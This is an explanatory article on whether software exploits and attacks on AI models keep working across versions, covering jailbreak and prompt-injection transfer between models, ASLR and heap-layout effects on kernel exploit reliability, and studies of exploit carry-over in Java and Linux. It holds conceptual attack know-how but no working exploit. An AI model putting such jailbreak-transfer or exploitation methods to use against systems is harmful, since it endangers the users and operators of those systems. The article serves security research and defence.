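# How well software exploits and attacks on AI models carry over to other versions

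## What does it mean for an attack to be reliable, or to carry over to another version?

A software exploit is code or input that uses a flaw in a program to produce an effect the attacker wants. An attack on an AI model, a system that learned its behaviour from data, is also an input, often plain text or a slightly altered picture. It gets the model to give a wrong or forbidden answer. Software companies ship updates and AI developers release new models, so an attack that worked last month may no longer work.

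People who write software exploits describe them as fragile, while machine-learning researchers have reported for about a decade that an input made to fool one model can fool another. Comparing the two fields requires precise terms, because "it works", "it transfers" and "it lasts" are separate claims, and any one of them can be true of an attack when the others are false.

### Flaws, exploits and versions

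A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone make it do what it should not. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability*, a reference page from a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of such flaws, lists configuration choices, unexpected interactions between systems and changes in the environment as possible causes, in addition to coding mistakes. So two machines can run identical copies of a program while only one is open to attack.

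Most bugs are not vulnerabilities. In the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) cite estimates of 3 to 20 bugs per thousand lines of code, and a tenth or a hundredth of that after thorough review. Only some of those bugs weaken security, and some of those are still useless to an attacker because no path leads from the flaw to any part of the program worth reaching. Where there is a path, someone can write an exploit. The effects of exploits range from crashing a service to remote code execution, where the victim's machine runs the attacker's code. If the software's maker has not yet released a fix, the flaw is a zero-day vulnerability.

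A version is one particular release of a program's code. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme (CVE) gives each catalogued flaw an identifier and, according to *Vulnerabilities* (2022) from the US standards agency NIST, associates it with specific versions of the code. A patch is a change to the code that corrects a fault. According to NIST's *patch management* (2016), patches are often the only fully effective answer to a software flaw. "Update" is a broader term, which NIST's glossary entry *Update* applies to both a patch and a whole new release that replaces the old one.

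A mitigation makes a flaw harder to exploit without removing it. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR), for instance, places a program's memory regions at unpredictable addresses. The CVE programme's definition also counts the code change that removes a flaw as a mitigation, but exploit writers usually mean protections against flaws nobody has found yet.

An old exploit can fail on a new version because the developer patched the flaw, turned on a new mitigation, or rewrote that part of the program for another reason and removed the flaw without knowing it existed. Ablon and Bogart call flaws of the last kind "code refactor" vulnerabilities and compare them to zombies, because they can still be exploited in older versions but not in the latest one.

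### Models and the attacks on them

A model has an architecture, which is the structure its designers chose, and weights, which are the numbers that training sets. RAND (2024) describes the weights as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities, and says the largest models need terabytes to store them. A checkpoint is one saved set of weights. Because nobody writes the weights by hand, a developer cannot remove a bad behaviour by finding and correcting a faulty line of code. The usual remedies are more training or a filter around the model.

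Training has two main stages. Pretraining starts from random weights and teaches the model general patterns from a vast amount of text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, for example by showing it good answers or rewarding answers that people prefer. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate the effects of the two stages. For each of 25 sets of training data, they did three pretraining runs that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. They used the final checkpoint of each run as a base model and ran the same safety post-training from it at least twice, changing only the order of the examples.

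"A new version" of an AI model is an ambiguous phrase. The developer may have post-trained the same base model again, or pretrained a new one from random weights. Users see a new model name in either case.

Users reach a model through a deployed system, which also includes standing instructions (the system prompt), filters, monitoring and account controls. A developer can change any of these overnight without changing the model's weights.

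*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by NIST, provides the standard vocabulary for attacks on AI models. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model gets it wrong. Spam filters were an early target, in 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently showed how to compute such inputs for neural networks. The change to a picture can be too small for a person to notice. It can also be made to a physical object, as when researchers stuck black and white stickers on road signs and a vision system misread them.

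A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injection, which people often confuse with jailbreaking, exploits the way applications put text from untrusted sources into the same input as the developer's instructions. The attacker may type the text directly or plant it in a web page or document that the model will later read, which is called indirect prompt injection. The weakness behind prompt injection is the closest that AI models and conventional software come to sharing a flaw. Vassilev and colleagues compare it to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases, because in both cases instructions and data travel through one channel.

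How an attacker can work depends on their access to the model. White-box access means having the weights and being able to watch the model's internal computations. Black-box, or query-only, access means sending inputs and reading answers, as any customer can. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) adds a more restrictive condition, "no-box" access, in which the attacker gets no feedback from the target model before the attack is final. White-box access makes optimised attacks possible, in which an automated search uses the model's internal values to find an input that works. An attacker who has white-box access to one model but not to another has to run the search on the first and hope that the result works on the second. The first model is the source, the second is the target, and transfer is the attack's success on the target.

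Vassilev and colleagues distinguish "universal" attacks, which work across many different requests to a model, from "transferable" attacks, which work on models other than the one they were found on.

### Reliability, carry-over and useful lifetime

Reliability is the share of attempts that succeed against one fixed target. Isosceles' *An Introduction to Exploit Reliability*, a blog post by the security researcher Ben Hawkes, describes an exploit with 90% reliability as one that fails one time in ten. An exploit fails when something in the running program, such as the arrangement of memory or the behaviour of a system call, differs from what the exploit's developer expected. When the target is important, a failure can do the attacker lasting harm. A browser that crashes after a click on a link makes its owner suspicious, the owner may call in experts, and the attacker may lose the vulnerability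 once somebody finds and fixes it. Hawkes notes that logic flaws, such as a server that can be tricked into running a command, typically allow very high reliability, while exploits for flaws that corrupt memory are much more delicate.

The outcome of an attack on a language model is uncertain because models are usually run with random sampling, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and an answer the next. Chang and colleagues therefore collected 20 responses from every model to every prompt and recorded the share that were not refusals. They call this share the model's "vulnerability" on that prompt, a different sense of the word from a flaw in code. The more common measure in the literature is the attack success rate, which Tan and colleagues define as the share of prompts that a judge, itself a language model, counts as successful.

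Reliability in the strict sense describes a single attack, so a success rate measured across many prompts doesn't show how reliable each one is. A rate of 60% might mean that 60 out of 100 prompts work every time and the other 40 never do, or that each of the 100 works six times in ten. Only trying each prompt repeatedly can distinguish the two cases.

An attack carries over if it also works, unchanged, on another version of its target. A highly reliable attack doesn't always carry over. An exploit for a logic flaw may succeed every time on version 5 and never on version 6 because the developer patched the flaw in between. Conversely, an exploit that works only half the time may keep working at that rate for years if nobody changes the relevant code.

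Whether an attack carries over also depends on whether the attacker may modify it. In the strict sense, only unmodified attacks count. Ablon and Bogart say an exploit's cost depends partly on code churn, meaning how likely a developer is to have to revisit the exploit and adapt it to new versions. If the exploit needs adapting, only the vulnerability has carried over. Similarly, a prompt's failure on a new model release doesn't show that other prompts would fail, and a fresh search might quickly find one that works.

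Useful lifetime is a length of time, and events outside the program can end it. The best-known estimate is from Ablon and Bogart, who had records of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. They put average life expectancy at 6.9 years after discovery of the vulnerability, though a quarter lasted less than a year and a half and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. These figures mostly measure how long vulnerabilities stay secret, not how long exploits keep working on new versions. The data count a vulnerability as dead once it becomes publicly known, but an exploit for a publicly known flaw still works on every machine whose owner has not installed the patch, and a flaw in a product that its maker has abandoned may never get a patch.

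The figures also predate AI that could do much of the work of finding flaws. In May 2026, The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* reported that Google had identified a zero-day exploit it believes a criminal group built with AI, and had stopped the group's plan to use it on a mass scale. Even a reliable exploit can stop being useful before its first large-scale use.

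### Two rates that both pass for "transfer"

The percentage of attacks that researchers report as having "transferred" may have either of two denominators. For example, researchers might make a batch of attacks on a source model, then try all of them on both the source and the target.

- Joint transfer rate = attacks that work on both models ÷ all attacks.
- Carry-over rate = attacks that work on both models ÷ attacks that work on the source.

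Suppose there are 100 attacks, of which 60 work on the source and 24 work on both the source and the target. The joint transfer rate, which is a share of all the attacks, is 24/100, or 24%. The carry-over rate, which is a share of only the attacks that work on the source, is 24/60, or 40%.

Tan and colleagues use the joint rate, which they call the "transfer success rate". They count the prompts that the judge marked as successes on both the source and the target, then divide by the total number of prompts. The joint rate equals the success rate on the source multiplied by the carry-over rate, here 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24. A low joint rate can therefore mean that attacks carry over poorly, or just that the method was weak on the source. If a second method produced 100 attacks, of which 30 worked on the source and 24 of those also worked on the target, its joint rate would again be 24%, but its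 carry-over rate would be 80%.

Many experiments report neither figure and give only the attack success rate on the target. This number also includes attacks that failed on the source and happened to work on the target. Say there were 10 of those in the first example:

| | Works on target | Fails on target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works on source | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Fails on source | 10 | 30 | 40 |
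| All attacks | 34 | 66 | 100 |

The success rate on the target is now 34%, a third number from the same batch. The most important comparison in the table for understanding why attacks transfer is between attacks that worked on the source, which succeed on the target 40% of the time, and attacks that failed on the source, which succeed 25% of the time. Success on the source therefore predicts success on the target, but only weakly. If both figures had been 40%, testing on the source would not have helped the attacker predict which attacks would work on the target, and the 40% would only have shown that the target was easy to attack.

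When a target's answers vary randomly, researchers must also decide how often an attack has to succeed to count as working. Chang and colleagues set a high threshold in advance: a prompt counts as reliably vulnerable for a model if the model does not refuse it in at least 90% of attempts. They then ask how often a prompt that meets this threshold on one model also meets it on another. A prompt that works 95% of the time on the source and 85% of the time on the target therefore counts as failing to carry over, although most attackers would be content with it and a threshold of 85% or lower would count it as a success.

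### Stolen weights

These distinctions matter in practice because leading models have leaked before. RAND cites incidents at Meta and the French company Mistral, and treats at least one as the permanent loss of a model that was then near the front of the field. Whoever holds the weights can run the model without the owner's restrictions or monitoring. They need only the architecture, which a thief might infer from the weights, and computing power, which RAND estimated in 2024 would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief has little need for jailbreaks, since further training can remove the stolen copy's refusals.

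The owner's live service may run a newer model than the stolen one, and it has filters and account controls around it. But the thief has white-box access to a related model and can search it for attacks, unseen by the owner, until the computing budget runs out. The owner cannot take the copy back and can only change what it deploys next. How many of the attacks that work on the stolen weights would still work on the systems the owner deploys afterwards?

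## Why can a software exploit fail on the very version it was written for?

An exploit can fail on a victim's machine even after its developer has tested it for weeks on the same version of the program, because the contents of memory differ between the two machines. This difference matters because most zero-day exploits work by corrupting memory, according to Isosceles.

A program keeps its data and instructions in memory at numbered locations called addresses. A memory-corruption flaw lets an attacker write to a location the program's author never meant them to reach. For example, a program might copy a request into a space too short for it, so the end of the request overwrites whatever comes next. Overwriting data at random usually crashes the program. To take control, the attacker has to overwrite something important, such as a stored address that determines which instructions run next,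 with a value that is right for that machine at that moment.

The attacker therefore needs to know where things are in memory, and often also the state of the heap (the memory a program requests as it runs) and what other processes will do while the exploit runs. They can't learn all this from the version number alone.

### Guessing an address

Address space layout randomization (ASLR) shifts a program's memory regions by a random amount when the program starts. Without it, addresses can be much the same every time. Wollman and Hastings (2026), in *Hardening the OSv Unikernel with Efficient Address Randomization*, describe a small operating system for cloud servers that lacked ASLR. Its memory layout was nearly identical from one running copy to the next, which made exploitation more repeatable.

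If the shift has n unpredictable bits, there are 2^n equally likely positions, so one blind guess succeeds with probability 2^-n. If the layout stays the same after a wrong guess, the attacker can rule out that position and will try about half the positions on average. If the layout changes after every wrong guess, the attacker can't rule any out and will need 2^n guesses on average.

| Unpredictable bits | Chance that one guess succeeds | Average guesses, same layout | Average guesses, new layout each time |
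|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 in 512 | about 256 | 512 |
| 16 | 1 in 65,536 | about 32,768 | 65,536 |
| 28 | 1 in 268 million | about 134 million | 268 million |

Changing the layout after every failure only doubles the work, which is the same as adding one bit. Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) made this point in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, the classic demonstration of how little protection a small n gives. They added a flaw modelled on a real one to a web server on 32-bit Linux, then attacked it. ASLR gave the location of the memory region they needed 16 unpredictable bits, and the server replaced each crashed process with one with the same layout. The attack took 216 seconds on average. They concluded that ASLR on 32-bit machines did little more than slow attacks down, and suggested moving to 64-bit machines, which have room for much larger shifts.

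On 64-bit Linux, ordinary programs now get 28 bits of randomness by default, according to *Oreo* (2024). At the speed of the 2004 attack, roughly 150 guesses a second, searching 28 bits would take ten days on average and crash a process 134 million times, so someone would probably notice the attack. *Cybersecurity through Entropy Injection* (2025) lists fewer bits for the location of shared code libraries on other systems, with only 16 on macOS and 19 on Windows 10.

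The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, has just 9 bits of randomness by default, according to *Oreo*. Each guess therefore has a 1 in 512 chance of being right, far higher than for the 2004 web server. But a wrong guess is likely to crash the whole machine, and if each restart brings a new layout, an attacker who guesses blindly will cause 511 crashes on average before the first success. So even a small n gives some protection when wrong guesses are this disruptive.

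### What a leaked address gives away

An attacker who can learn an address doesn't have to guess. ASLR moves a whole region by the same amount, so distances within the region don't change, and anyone with a copy of the program can measure them. One leaked address reveals the shift and, as Shacham and colleagues noted, every other address in that region. The leak reduces n to zero for that region, whether it started at 9 or 28. If the leak works every time, the exploit is about as reliable as it would be without ASLR. Leaks remain an active area of research. Maar, in *From KernelSnitch to Practical msg_msg/pipe_buffer Heap KASLR Leaks*, tested one on nine systems, with kernels as recent as version 6.18.

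Sometimes the attacker doesn't need a leak. Google Project Zero's *Defeating KASLR by Doing Nothing at All* (2025) reports that Android kernels on Arm processors do not randomise one large part of their memory map, and that Pixel phones load the kernel at the same physical address every time they start. Together, these make some kernel data addresses predictable even with kernel ASLR (KASLR) switched on. The researcher had been working on a Pixel exploit without a leak, and says the two gaps made it much simpler and probably more reliable. The Linux kernel and Pixel teams both consider the behaviour intended. Project Zero advises against trusting kernel ASLR to stop an attacker who can already run code on the device, but says it is still important against remote attacks.

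The measured distances are specific to one build of the software, so a new version can also break an exploit. When Google Project Zero (2026) adapted part of an exploit chain from the Pixel 9 to the Pixel 10, most of the changes were updates to such distances.

Some mitigations block a whole method of attack, rather than making an exploit fail some of the time as ASLR does. The web server in the 2004 study also had a protection that makes each region of memory either writable or executable, never both. An attacker therefore can't run instructions they have just written into memory, and has to redirect the program to code that is already there. This makes knowing the address of existing code much more important, so ASLR and this protection are stronger together than either is alone.

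### The heap and the other processes on the machine

An exploit that uses a flaw in the heap usually depends on one piece of data being directly beside another, or in the slot that another has just vacated. The attacker can influence this layout by sending requests that make the program reserve and release memory. But when the target is the kernel, everything else running on the machine uses the same heap and can change the layout, which can make the exploit fail.

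Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022) measured how much this matters most systematically, in *Playing for K(H)eaps*. They collected 17 Linux kernel flaws with public exploits. Five were overflows past the end of an object, nine involved the kernel using memory after releasing it, and three involved it releasing memory twice. They put each flaw back into the same kernel, version 4.15, and built a baseline exploit for it without any of the techniques developers use to improve reliability. They then ran each exploit 5,000 times in a virtual machine, both when the machine was idle and when it was running a benchmark with more than 150 threads. The part of the heap most active under this load had almost 58,000 background operations a second on each processor, compared with about one a second when the machine was idle.

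On average, the baseline exploits succeeded 51.7% of the time on the idle machine and 25.5% on the busy one. The two conditions differed only in what else the machine was doing. Some exploits dropped much further, one from 99% to 23% and another from 96% to 0.28%.

By monitoring the kernel during these runs, Zeng and colleagues identified four causes of failure:

- Earlier activity has left the heap in an arrangement that the exploit's developer didn't assume.
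- The operating system moves the exploit to another processor partway through. Each processor keeps its own list of free slots, so the slot the exploit has just released is no longer the one it gets back.
- The processor switches to another process at a delicate moment, and that process takes the slot.
- The kernel postpones some operations to save time, so the attacker can't tell exactly when the corruption will happen.

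Exploit developers have techniques for each of these, such as bringing the heap into a known state first, keeping the work on one processor and shortening the periods when the exploit is most likely to fail. They don't always know when the techniques help. Zeng and colleagues interviewed 11 experienced developers and researchers, and seven believed that one common way of tidying the heap worked for every type of flaw. In the tests on the idle machine, it helped all five overflow exploits but made nine of the other twelve worse, and the success rate of one of those nine fell from 98% to 0.1%.

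Combining four techniques, including one the paper introduced, worked much better. This table gives average success rates calculated from the paper's results for each exploit. Only 12 of the 17 public exploits were complete enough to test as published, so the last two rows cover only those 12 flaws.

| | Idle | Busy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 baseline exploits | 51.7% | 25.5% | 38.6% |
| Same 17 flaws, combined techniques | 96.8% | 85.1% | 90.9% |
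| 12 exploits as published | 79.7% | 54.3% | 67.0% |
| Same 12 flaws, combined techniques | 97.7% | 84.7% | 91.2% |

The gain over the published exploits is smaller than the paper's abstract suggests. Zeng and colleagues report a relative improvement of 67.86% over the work of professional researchers, from 54.30% to 91.15%. But 54.30% is the published exploits' average on the busy machine alone, while 91.15% is an average over both conditions. When both averages cover both conditions, the rise is from 67.0% to 91.2%, a relative improvement of about 36%.

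That's still a large gain, and the flaws themselves hadn't changed. A low success rate may reflect the developer's skill as much as the flaw. One exploit still mostly failed on the busy machine, reaching only 0.76%, although it went from almost never working to 85% on the idle one.

### Reliability on newer kernels

Version 4.15 dates from January 2018, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of the same 17 exploits on a recent kernel. *SoK*, a survey of automated kernel exploitation by Kurmus, Mambretti and colleagues (2025), lists poor reproducibility across kernel versions as an open problem that makes papers hard to compare. Later work provides evidence about parts of the process and about other exploits.

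Linux developers have since made the heap harder to manipulate, mainly by separating different kinds of data. According to *SLUBStick* (2024), a finer separation introduced in version 5.14 made one family of attacks too unreliable for practical use. The paper presents a technique that brought the success rate of the crucial memory-reuse step back above 99% for some parts of the heap and above 82% for others.

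Some newer protections have even helped attackers. Popov (2025), in *Slab allocator hardening and cross-cache attacks*, tested two of them on Ubuntu Server 24.04. One keeps user-controlled data in separate groups, and the other spreads ordinary requests randomly across several copies of each group. They blocked the simple form of attack but made attacks that cross from one group to another "completely stable". Konovalov (2025) agreed in a reply on the same mailing list, explaining that separating the data also removes unrelated activity from the group the attacker is working in. That activity had been one of the main reasons such attacks failed.

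Migliorelli, Mambretti and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Cache Attacks for the Linux Kernel via PCP Massaging*, measured how often one step of these attacks, getting two groups of data side by side, worked on kernel 6.8. It succeeded more than 90% of the time in most settings, including under heavy load. The rate fell to between 41% and 56% when the two groups used blocks of different sizes and the process could move between processors, and to about 20% in the least favourable arrangement. These rates cover only the layout, and a complete exploit has other steps that can fail. They also reflect the default settings of most distributions, which leave the random spreading off. The kernel's maintainers have not accepted a stronger proposal, partly because of its effect on performance.

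The best current figures for complete exploits come from Android. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) had an OpenAI model write exploits for kernel flaws whose fixes were already public. It produced 17 that could take full control of a virtual phone from an ordinary app, with production mitigations switched on. They ran each exploit ten times, each time on a fresh copy of the phone. The median success rate was 90%. Fifteen of the 17 worked in at least eight runs, including seven that worked in all ten. The other two worked in three runs and one run.

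Five of the exploits did poorly at first and needed more work. The model raised one exploit's success rate from 40% to 100% for less than $8 in usage costs, while another was still at 30% after $305. Shehada and Qian attribute the differences mainly to whether the exploit has to win a race, meaning that it works only if one operation finishes before another, and whether it can safely try again after losing.

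This 90% can't be compared with the 38.6% or 90.9% from 2022 to show a trend, because the samples are too different. The Android test included only exploits that had made it through development. The model had started from 38 flaws, and in two cases it got an exploit working but ran out of budget before making it dependable, so those never reached the reliability test. A freshly started phone is also closer to the idle machine of 2022 than to the busy one. With only ten trials, nine successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 60% to 98%. The results do show that kernel exploits can be reliable despite modern mitigations. Google, which pays researchers for kernel exploits, only accepts those that work at least 70% of the time on one of its hardened test systems, which uses the random spreading that Popov tested.

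Phone makers have added more randomness to the heap. According to Isosceles, Android's standard memory allocator for apps puts data in random positions, and the iOS kernel sorts types of data into random groups that change each time the device starts. An exploit developer can't learn the grouping in advance by studying their own phone.

### What a failed attempt costs

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, an exploit fails (1 − p)/p times on average before its first success. That is 1.6 failures at a reliability of 38.6%, and 0.1 at 90.9%. A failed kernel exploit often crashes the whole machine.

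How much a failed exploit matters depends on the target. An attacker scanning the internet for any vulnerable server can move on to the next one, but an attacker after one particular person may get only one or two clicks on a malicious link, or a few minutes within range of a phone's Wi-Fi, and can't count on a second try. A suspicious crash may also lead defenders to find and fix the vulnerability.

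Attackers don't always know how a target is configured until after the exploit has worked. Security software has broken browser exploits by altering system functions in ways the exploit's developer hadn't planned for. Hawkes says in the Isosceles post that attackers tend to assume a crash will lead to detection. Software makers do receive crash reports from their users, and analysts have found some exploits by searching them, but this is hard because most suspicious-looking crashes come from faulty hardware or badly written third-party software.

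Unreliable exploits can also mislead defenders. Zeng and colleagues warn that developers with too many bugs to fix may put off the ones that seem hard to exploit. In their own results, the success rate for several of the flaws rose from below 2% to above 99% once the exploit used the right techniques.

### Flaws in program logic

An attacker can exploit a logic flaw, which is a mistake in what the program was written to allow, without corrupting memory. For example, a server might let a user read files outside the folder they are supposed to see. The attacker doesn't need to know any memory addresses, because the program handles them itself, and the state of the heap usually makes no difference.

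Isosceles points out that most of the flaws on the US government's lists of those attackers are known to use are not memory-corruption flaws, and that logic flaws are common on these lists. Hawkes doesn't think this is a coincidence, since exploits that nearly always work are also the easiest to use on a large scale.

A recent example, Copy Fail, affected Linux kernels from version 4.17 until developers fixed it in 2026. A mistake in the kernel's encryption features let an ordinary user take over the machine by changing the in-memory copy of a file, even if they only had permission to read it. CERT Coordination Center's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026) says a user could do this reliably "without race conditions or timing dependencies". According to Schneier, in *Copy.Fail Linux Vulnerability*, the same exploit worked unmodified on Ubuntu,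 Debian, Fedora and most other distributions, with no addresses to adjust for each one.

Some memory corruption exploits are also reliable. Seven of the 17 Android exploits that Shehada and Qian tested worked in all ten trials, either because nothing in them depended on chance or because they could check the memory layout first and retry safely. Exploits for logic flaws can fail too, usually because of how a machine is set up. The Copy Fail exploit needs a particular kernel component and fails every time on a machine without it. The CERT Coordination Center advised administrators who couldn't install the patch immediately to disable that component.

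## How often does a software exploit survive a change of version?

Exploit developers mostly write for one version of a program. *AEM*, a 2023 paper by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, studied 78 public exploits for the Linux kernel and found that developers had written about 80% of them for a single version. The team identified the target versions from the developers' articles and code comments, and counted an exploit as single-version if its developer named none. The figure therefore describes which versions developers had in mind, and the exploits would have to be run on other versions to find out whether they work there.

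An exploit can fail on another version of a program for two reasons. The version may still contain the flaw but differ in some other way, such as the name of a function the exploit calls, in which case someone may be able to repair the exploit. Or the version may not contain the flaw, because the developers have patched it or hadn't yet introduced it, in which case the exploit can't be repaired. A fair carry-over rate for software therefore counts only versions that contain the flaw, and researchers have to identify those versions without relying on the exploit.

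### Unchanged exploits on old and new Java libraries

Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test so far, described in *A Large-scale Empirical Study on the Generalizability of Disclosed Java Library Vulnerability*. A library is a package of ready-made code that other programs include, and Maven Central, the public repository for Java libraries, keeps most old versions available. The team collected exploits from vulnerability reports, earlier research and the tests developers write when they patch a flaw. They got 259 exploits working, for 224 vulnerabilities in 128 libraries. They then ran each exploit against its library's release history, changing only the library version. The test covered 28,150 versions.

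Two of the researchers separately traced when each flaw entered the code and when a patch removed it, then checked the source code of the releases. They labelled 14,378 versions as vulnerable and 13,772 as not vulnerable.

The unchanged exploits worked on 11,931 of the vulnerable versions, or 83.0%. Averaging by vulnerability gives 81.4% and averaging by library gives 79.9%, so the high rate is not due to a few libraries with very long histories. Dividing by all 28,150 versions would have lowered the rate to 42%, because nearly half of them had no flaw to exploit.

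On versions without the flaw, the exploits seemed to work in only 89 cases, or 0.6%. In 33 of these, the exploit's built-in check was out of date and wrongly reported a success. In the other 56, the patch had added a safer option that programmers must turn on themselves, and the exploit called the library without it. Programs that also leave the option off remain exposed after the update. Apart from these cases, whether an exploit still worked depended mostly on whether the flaw was still there.

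The remaining 2,447 vulnerable versions are the broken exploits. In 1,769 cases the exploit couldn't be built or started with the other version of the library, and in 678 it ran without triggering the flaw. (The paper's breakdown of causes moves six cases between these groups, to give 1,775 and 672.) Two experienced researchers then tried to repair the exploits by hand:

| Why the exploit failed | Vulnerable versions | Repaired | Average time, by type of repair |
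|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong Java version or another problem with the surroundings | 164 | 154 (94%) | 3 to 21 minutes |
| The library's functions had changed, moved or disappeared | 1,611 | 1,432 (89%) | 14 to 26 minutes |
| It ran but didn't trigger the flaw, or its check missed the effect | 672 | 299 (44%) | 37 to 55 minutes |
| All failures | 2,447 | 1,885 (77%) | |

The repairs raised coverage from 83.0% to 96.1% of the vulnerable versions. For 1,067 versions, the researchers only had to adapt the exploit to renamed or reorganised library code. The 672 exploits that ran without apparent effect were harder to repair, because the researchers had to work out why the library handled the malicious input differently. In 69 of these cases, the exploit had triggered the flaw but its built-in check had missed it.

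The researchers couldn't repair the exploits for 562 versions. Many of these were older releases that contained the vulnerable code but lacked a feature the exploit needed to reach it. Some of the missing 4% may therefore be versions in which no exploit could reach the flaw.

It is less certain how far the 83% applies to real attacks. The study's exploits are small demonstration programs that call the library directly to show that it misbehaves. Each demonstration has to be built against each version of the library, and most of the failures happened at that step. An attacker normally sends malicious data to an application whose owner has already made it work with the installed version, so many of those build failures might not matter. The exploits triggered the flaw in 95% of the vulnerable versions where they ran. But a real attacker also has to get the data past the rest of the application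 and do something useful once the flaw is triggered, and the study didn't measure how often either would succeed.

### Versions that no database lists

Most organisations look up their software version in a vulnerability database to decide whether they are exposed. Chen and colleagues compared five databases with their own labels of which versions were vulnerable, and found that the best, from the security company Snyk, listed 91.4% of those versions. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) listed 75.4%. Exploits worked on 1,104 versions that Snyk had missed. The team reported the gaps it found in the NVD, whose maintainers have since added 796 versions.

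Nguyen-Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *CrossPloit*, focused on these gaps in Python software for building websites. For each flaw, they found the earliest release that any of four databases listed as affected, then tested the five releases just before it. They confirmed 149 vulnerable versions across 45 flaws. The unchanged exploit worked on only 22 of the 149 versions (15%).

The difference from the Java result comes at least partly from the choice of versions. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues left out every listed version, including the one the exploit was written for, and looked only at older code. A version may also be missing from the databases because the public exploit doesn't affect it. For example, an exploit that makes the Django web framework very slow had no effect on Django 4.0. But the same routine had the same weakness through another path, and a modified exploit increased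 its running time from 4 milliseconds to 7 seconds. Django's developers had stopped supporting version 4.0 before the flaw became public, so they never assessed that version.

An organisation that tests its software with the published exploit can therefore get false reassurance, because a failed exploit is weak evidence that a version is safe, especially if the version is old.

### Linux distributions

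Most Linux users run a distribution, such as Ubuntu or Fedora. Its makers take a version of the kernel, choose which features to include and add their own changes. Researchers often look for kernel bugs in the main development version, which hardly anyone uses for daily work. Google's automated testing system, syzbot, finds thousands of bugs there and tries to write a small program that triggers each one.

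*SyzBridge* (Zou, Hao and colleagues, 2024) ran the test programs for 230 of these bugs on 43 releases of Ubuntu, Fedora, Debian and SUSE, leaving out releases that already had the patch. On average, a distribution reproduced 19.1% of the bugs when the test program ran as root (with full administrator rights) and 0.9% when it ran as an ordinary user. These figures are generous, because a bug counted as reproduced on a distribution if it was reproduced on any one of its releases.

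These percentages are far below the Java figure, but most of the failures weren't broken test programs. The team picked 50 bugs that didn't already work for an ordinary user and examined each by hand on one release of each distribution, making 200 combinations:

- In 120, the distribution had never contained the faulty code.
- In another 41, the source code contained the fault, but the distribution's makers had left out a part of the kernel that was needed to trigger it.
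- In the other 39, triggering the bug was possible in principle. The unchanged test program succeeded as root in 18 of them, or 46%.

Of the last 21 failures, 20 were caused by the system the test program ran on. On some systems, background programs were using something the test needed or disturbing its timing, and on others the relevant part of the kernel was installed but not loaded. The other failure occurred because the kernel code around the bug had changed. So the 19.1% mostly measures how few of the development version's bugs are present and reachable in a distribution.

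Another cause of the 0.9% is that Syzbot runs its test programs as root, so they freely use features that are closed to ordinary users. A test program can fail for an ordinary user even if the flaw is present and another program could reach it without root access.

### Exploits on other kernel versions

Jiang and colleagues' study is closer to the Java study, because it started with real exploits and excluded kernels without the flaw. They got 28 of their 78 exploits working and gathered 13 kernels, mainly versions 4.1 to 4.16 but also some Ubuntu and Android variants. This gave 182 pairings of an exploit with a vulnerable kernel it wasn't written for. The unchanged exploit worked in 92 of them, or 51%.

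That rate is surprisingly high, given that most exploits in the collection were intended for a single version. All 90 failures on vulnerable kernels came from 15 of the 28 exploits, so the 51% average is a poor guide to how any particular exploit will perform.

An exploit counted as a success only if it gained the same kind of control over the kernel as on its original version, for example by redirecting the kernel to instructions of the attacker's choice. According to Jiang and colleagues, all 28 exploits could trigger their flaw on every vulnerable kernel in the collection. The 90 failures came later, when the exploit tried to turn the resulting error into control.

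### Why the rates differ so much

| Test | What the percentage covers | What counted as success | Worked unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java libraries (Chen and colleagues) | 14,378 vulnerable versions | The flaw's effect appeared | 83% |
| Linux kernels (Jiang and colleagues) | 182 combinations of exploit and vulnerable kernel | The exploit gained control | 51% |
| Linux distributions, as root (Zou and colleagues) | 230 bugs, many absent from the distribution | The bug appeared | 19% |
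| Python web software (Nguyen-Huu and colleagues) | 149 vulnerable versions missing from databases | The flaw's effect appeared | 15% |

Much of the gap between the 83% for Java and the 51% for Linux arises because the studies defined success differently. If Jiang and colleagues had counted every exploit that triggered the flaw as a success, as the Java study did, their rate for Linux would have been 100%.

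Gaining control is more fragile because it usually depends on distances in memory, which change when developers add a field to a data structure. In one failed case, the item the exploit had to overwrite had moved eight bytes. Java code instead refers to functions and data by name, and the Java system determines their position in memory. A Java library's developers can therefore rearrange its internal data without breaking an exploit, but renaming a function can break one.

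The programming language doesn't fully explain how well exploits carry over. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study by Dai and colleagues, who tested 470 vulnerable versions of programs written in C and C++, where memory corruption is common. Unchanged exploits failed on only 21.1% of them, close to the 17.0% for Java. That study also counted an exploit as working if it triggered the flaw. Exploits that only need to trigger a flaw seem to carry over well in both kinds of language, while those that take control through memory corruption seem to carry over less well.

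Configuration also matters more for a kernel than for a Java library. Everyone who downloads a given version of a Java library gets the same code, but two distributions based on the same kernel version may include different features and give ordinary users different rights.

### Copy Fail, one exploit for many distributions

Copy Fail, the logic flaw that became public in April 2026, doesn't face these obstacles, since distributions commonly make the affected part of the kernel available to ordinary users. CERT-EU's *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel ("Copy Fail")* (2026), an advisory from the European Union's cybersecurity service, lists every mainstream distribution with a kernel built since 2017 as affected. TechRadar reported that Theori, the security company that found the flaw, says its exploit works unchanged on every distribution.

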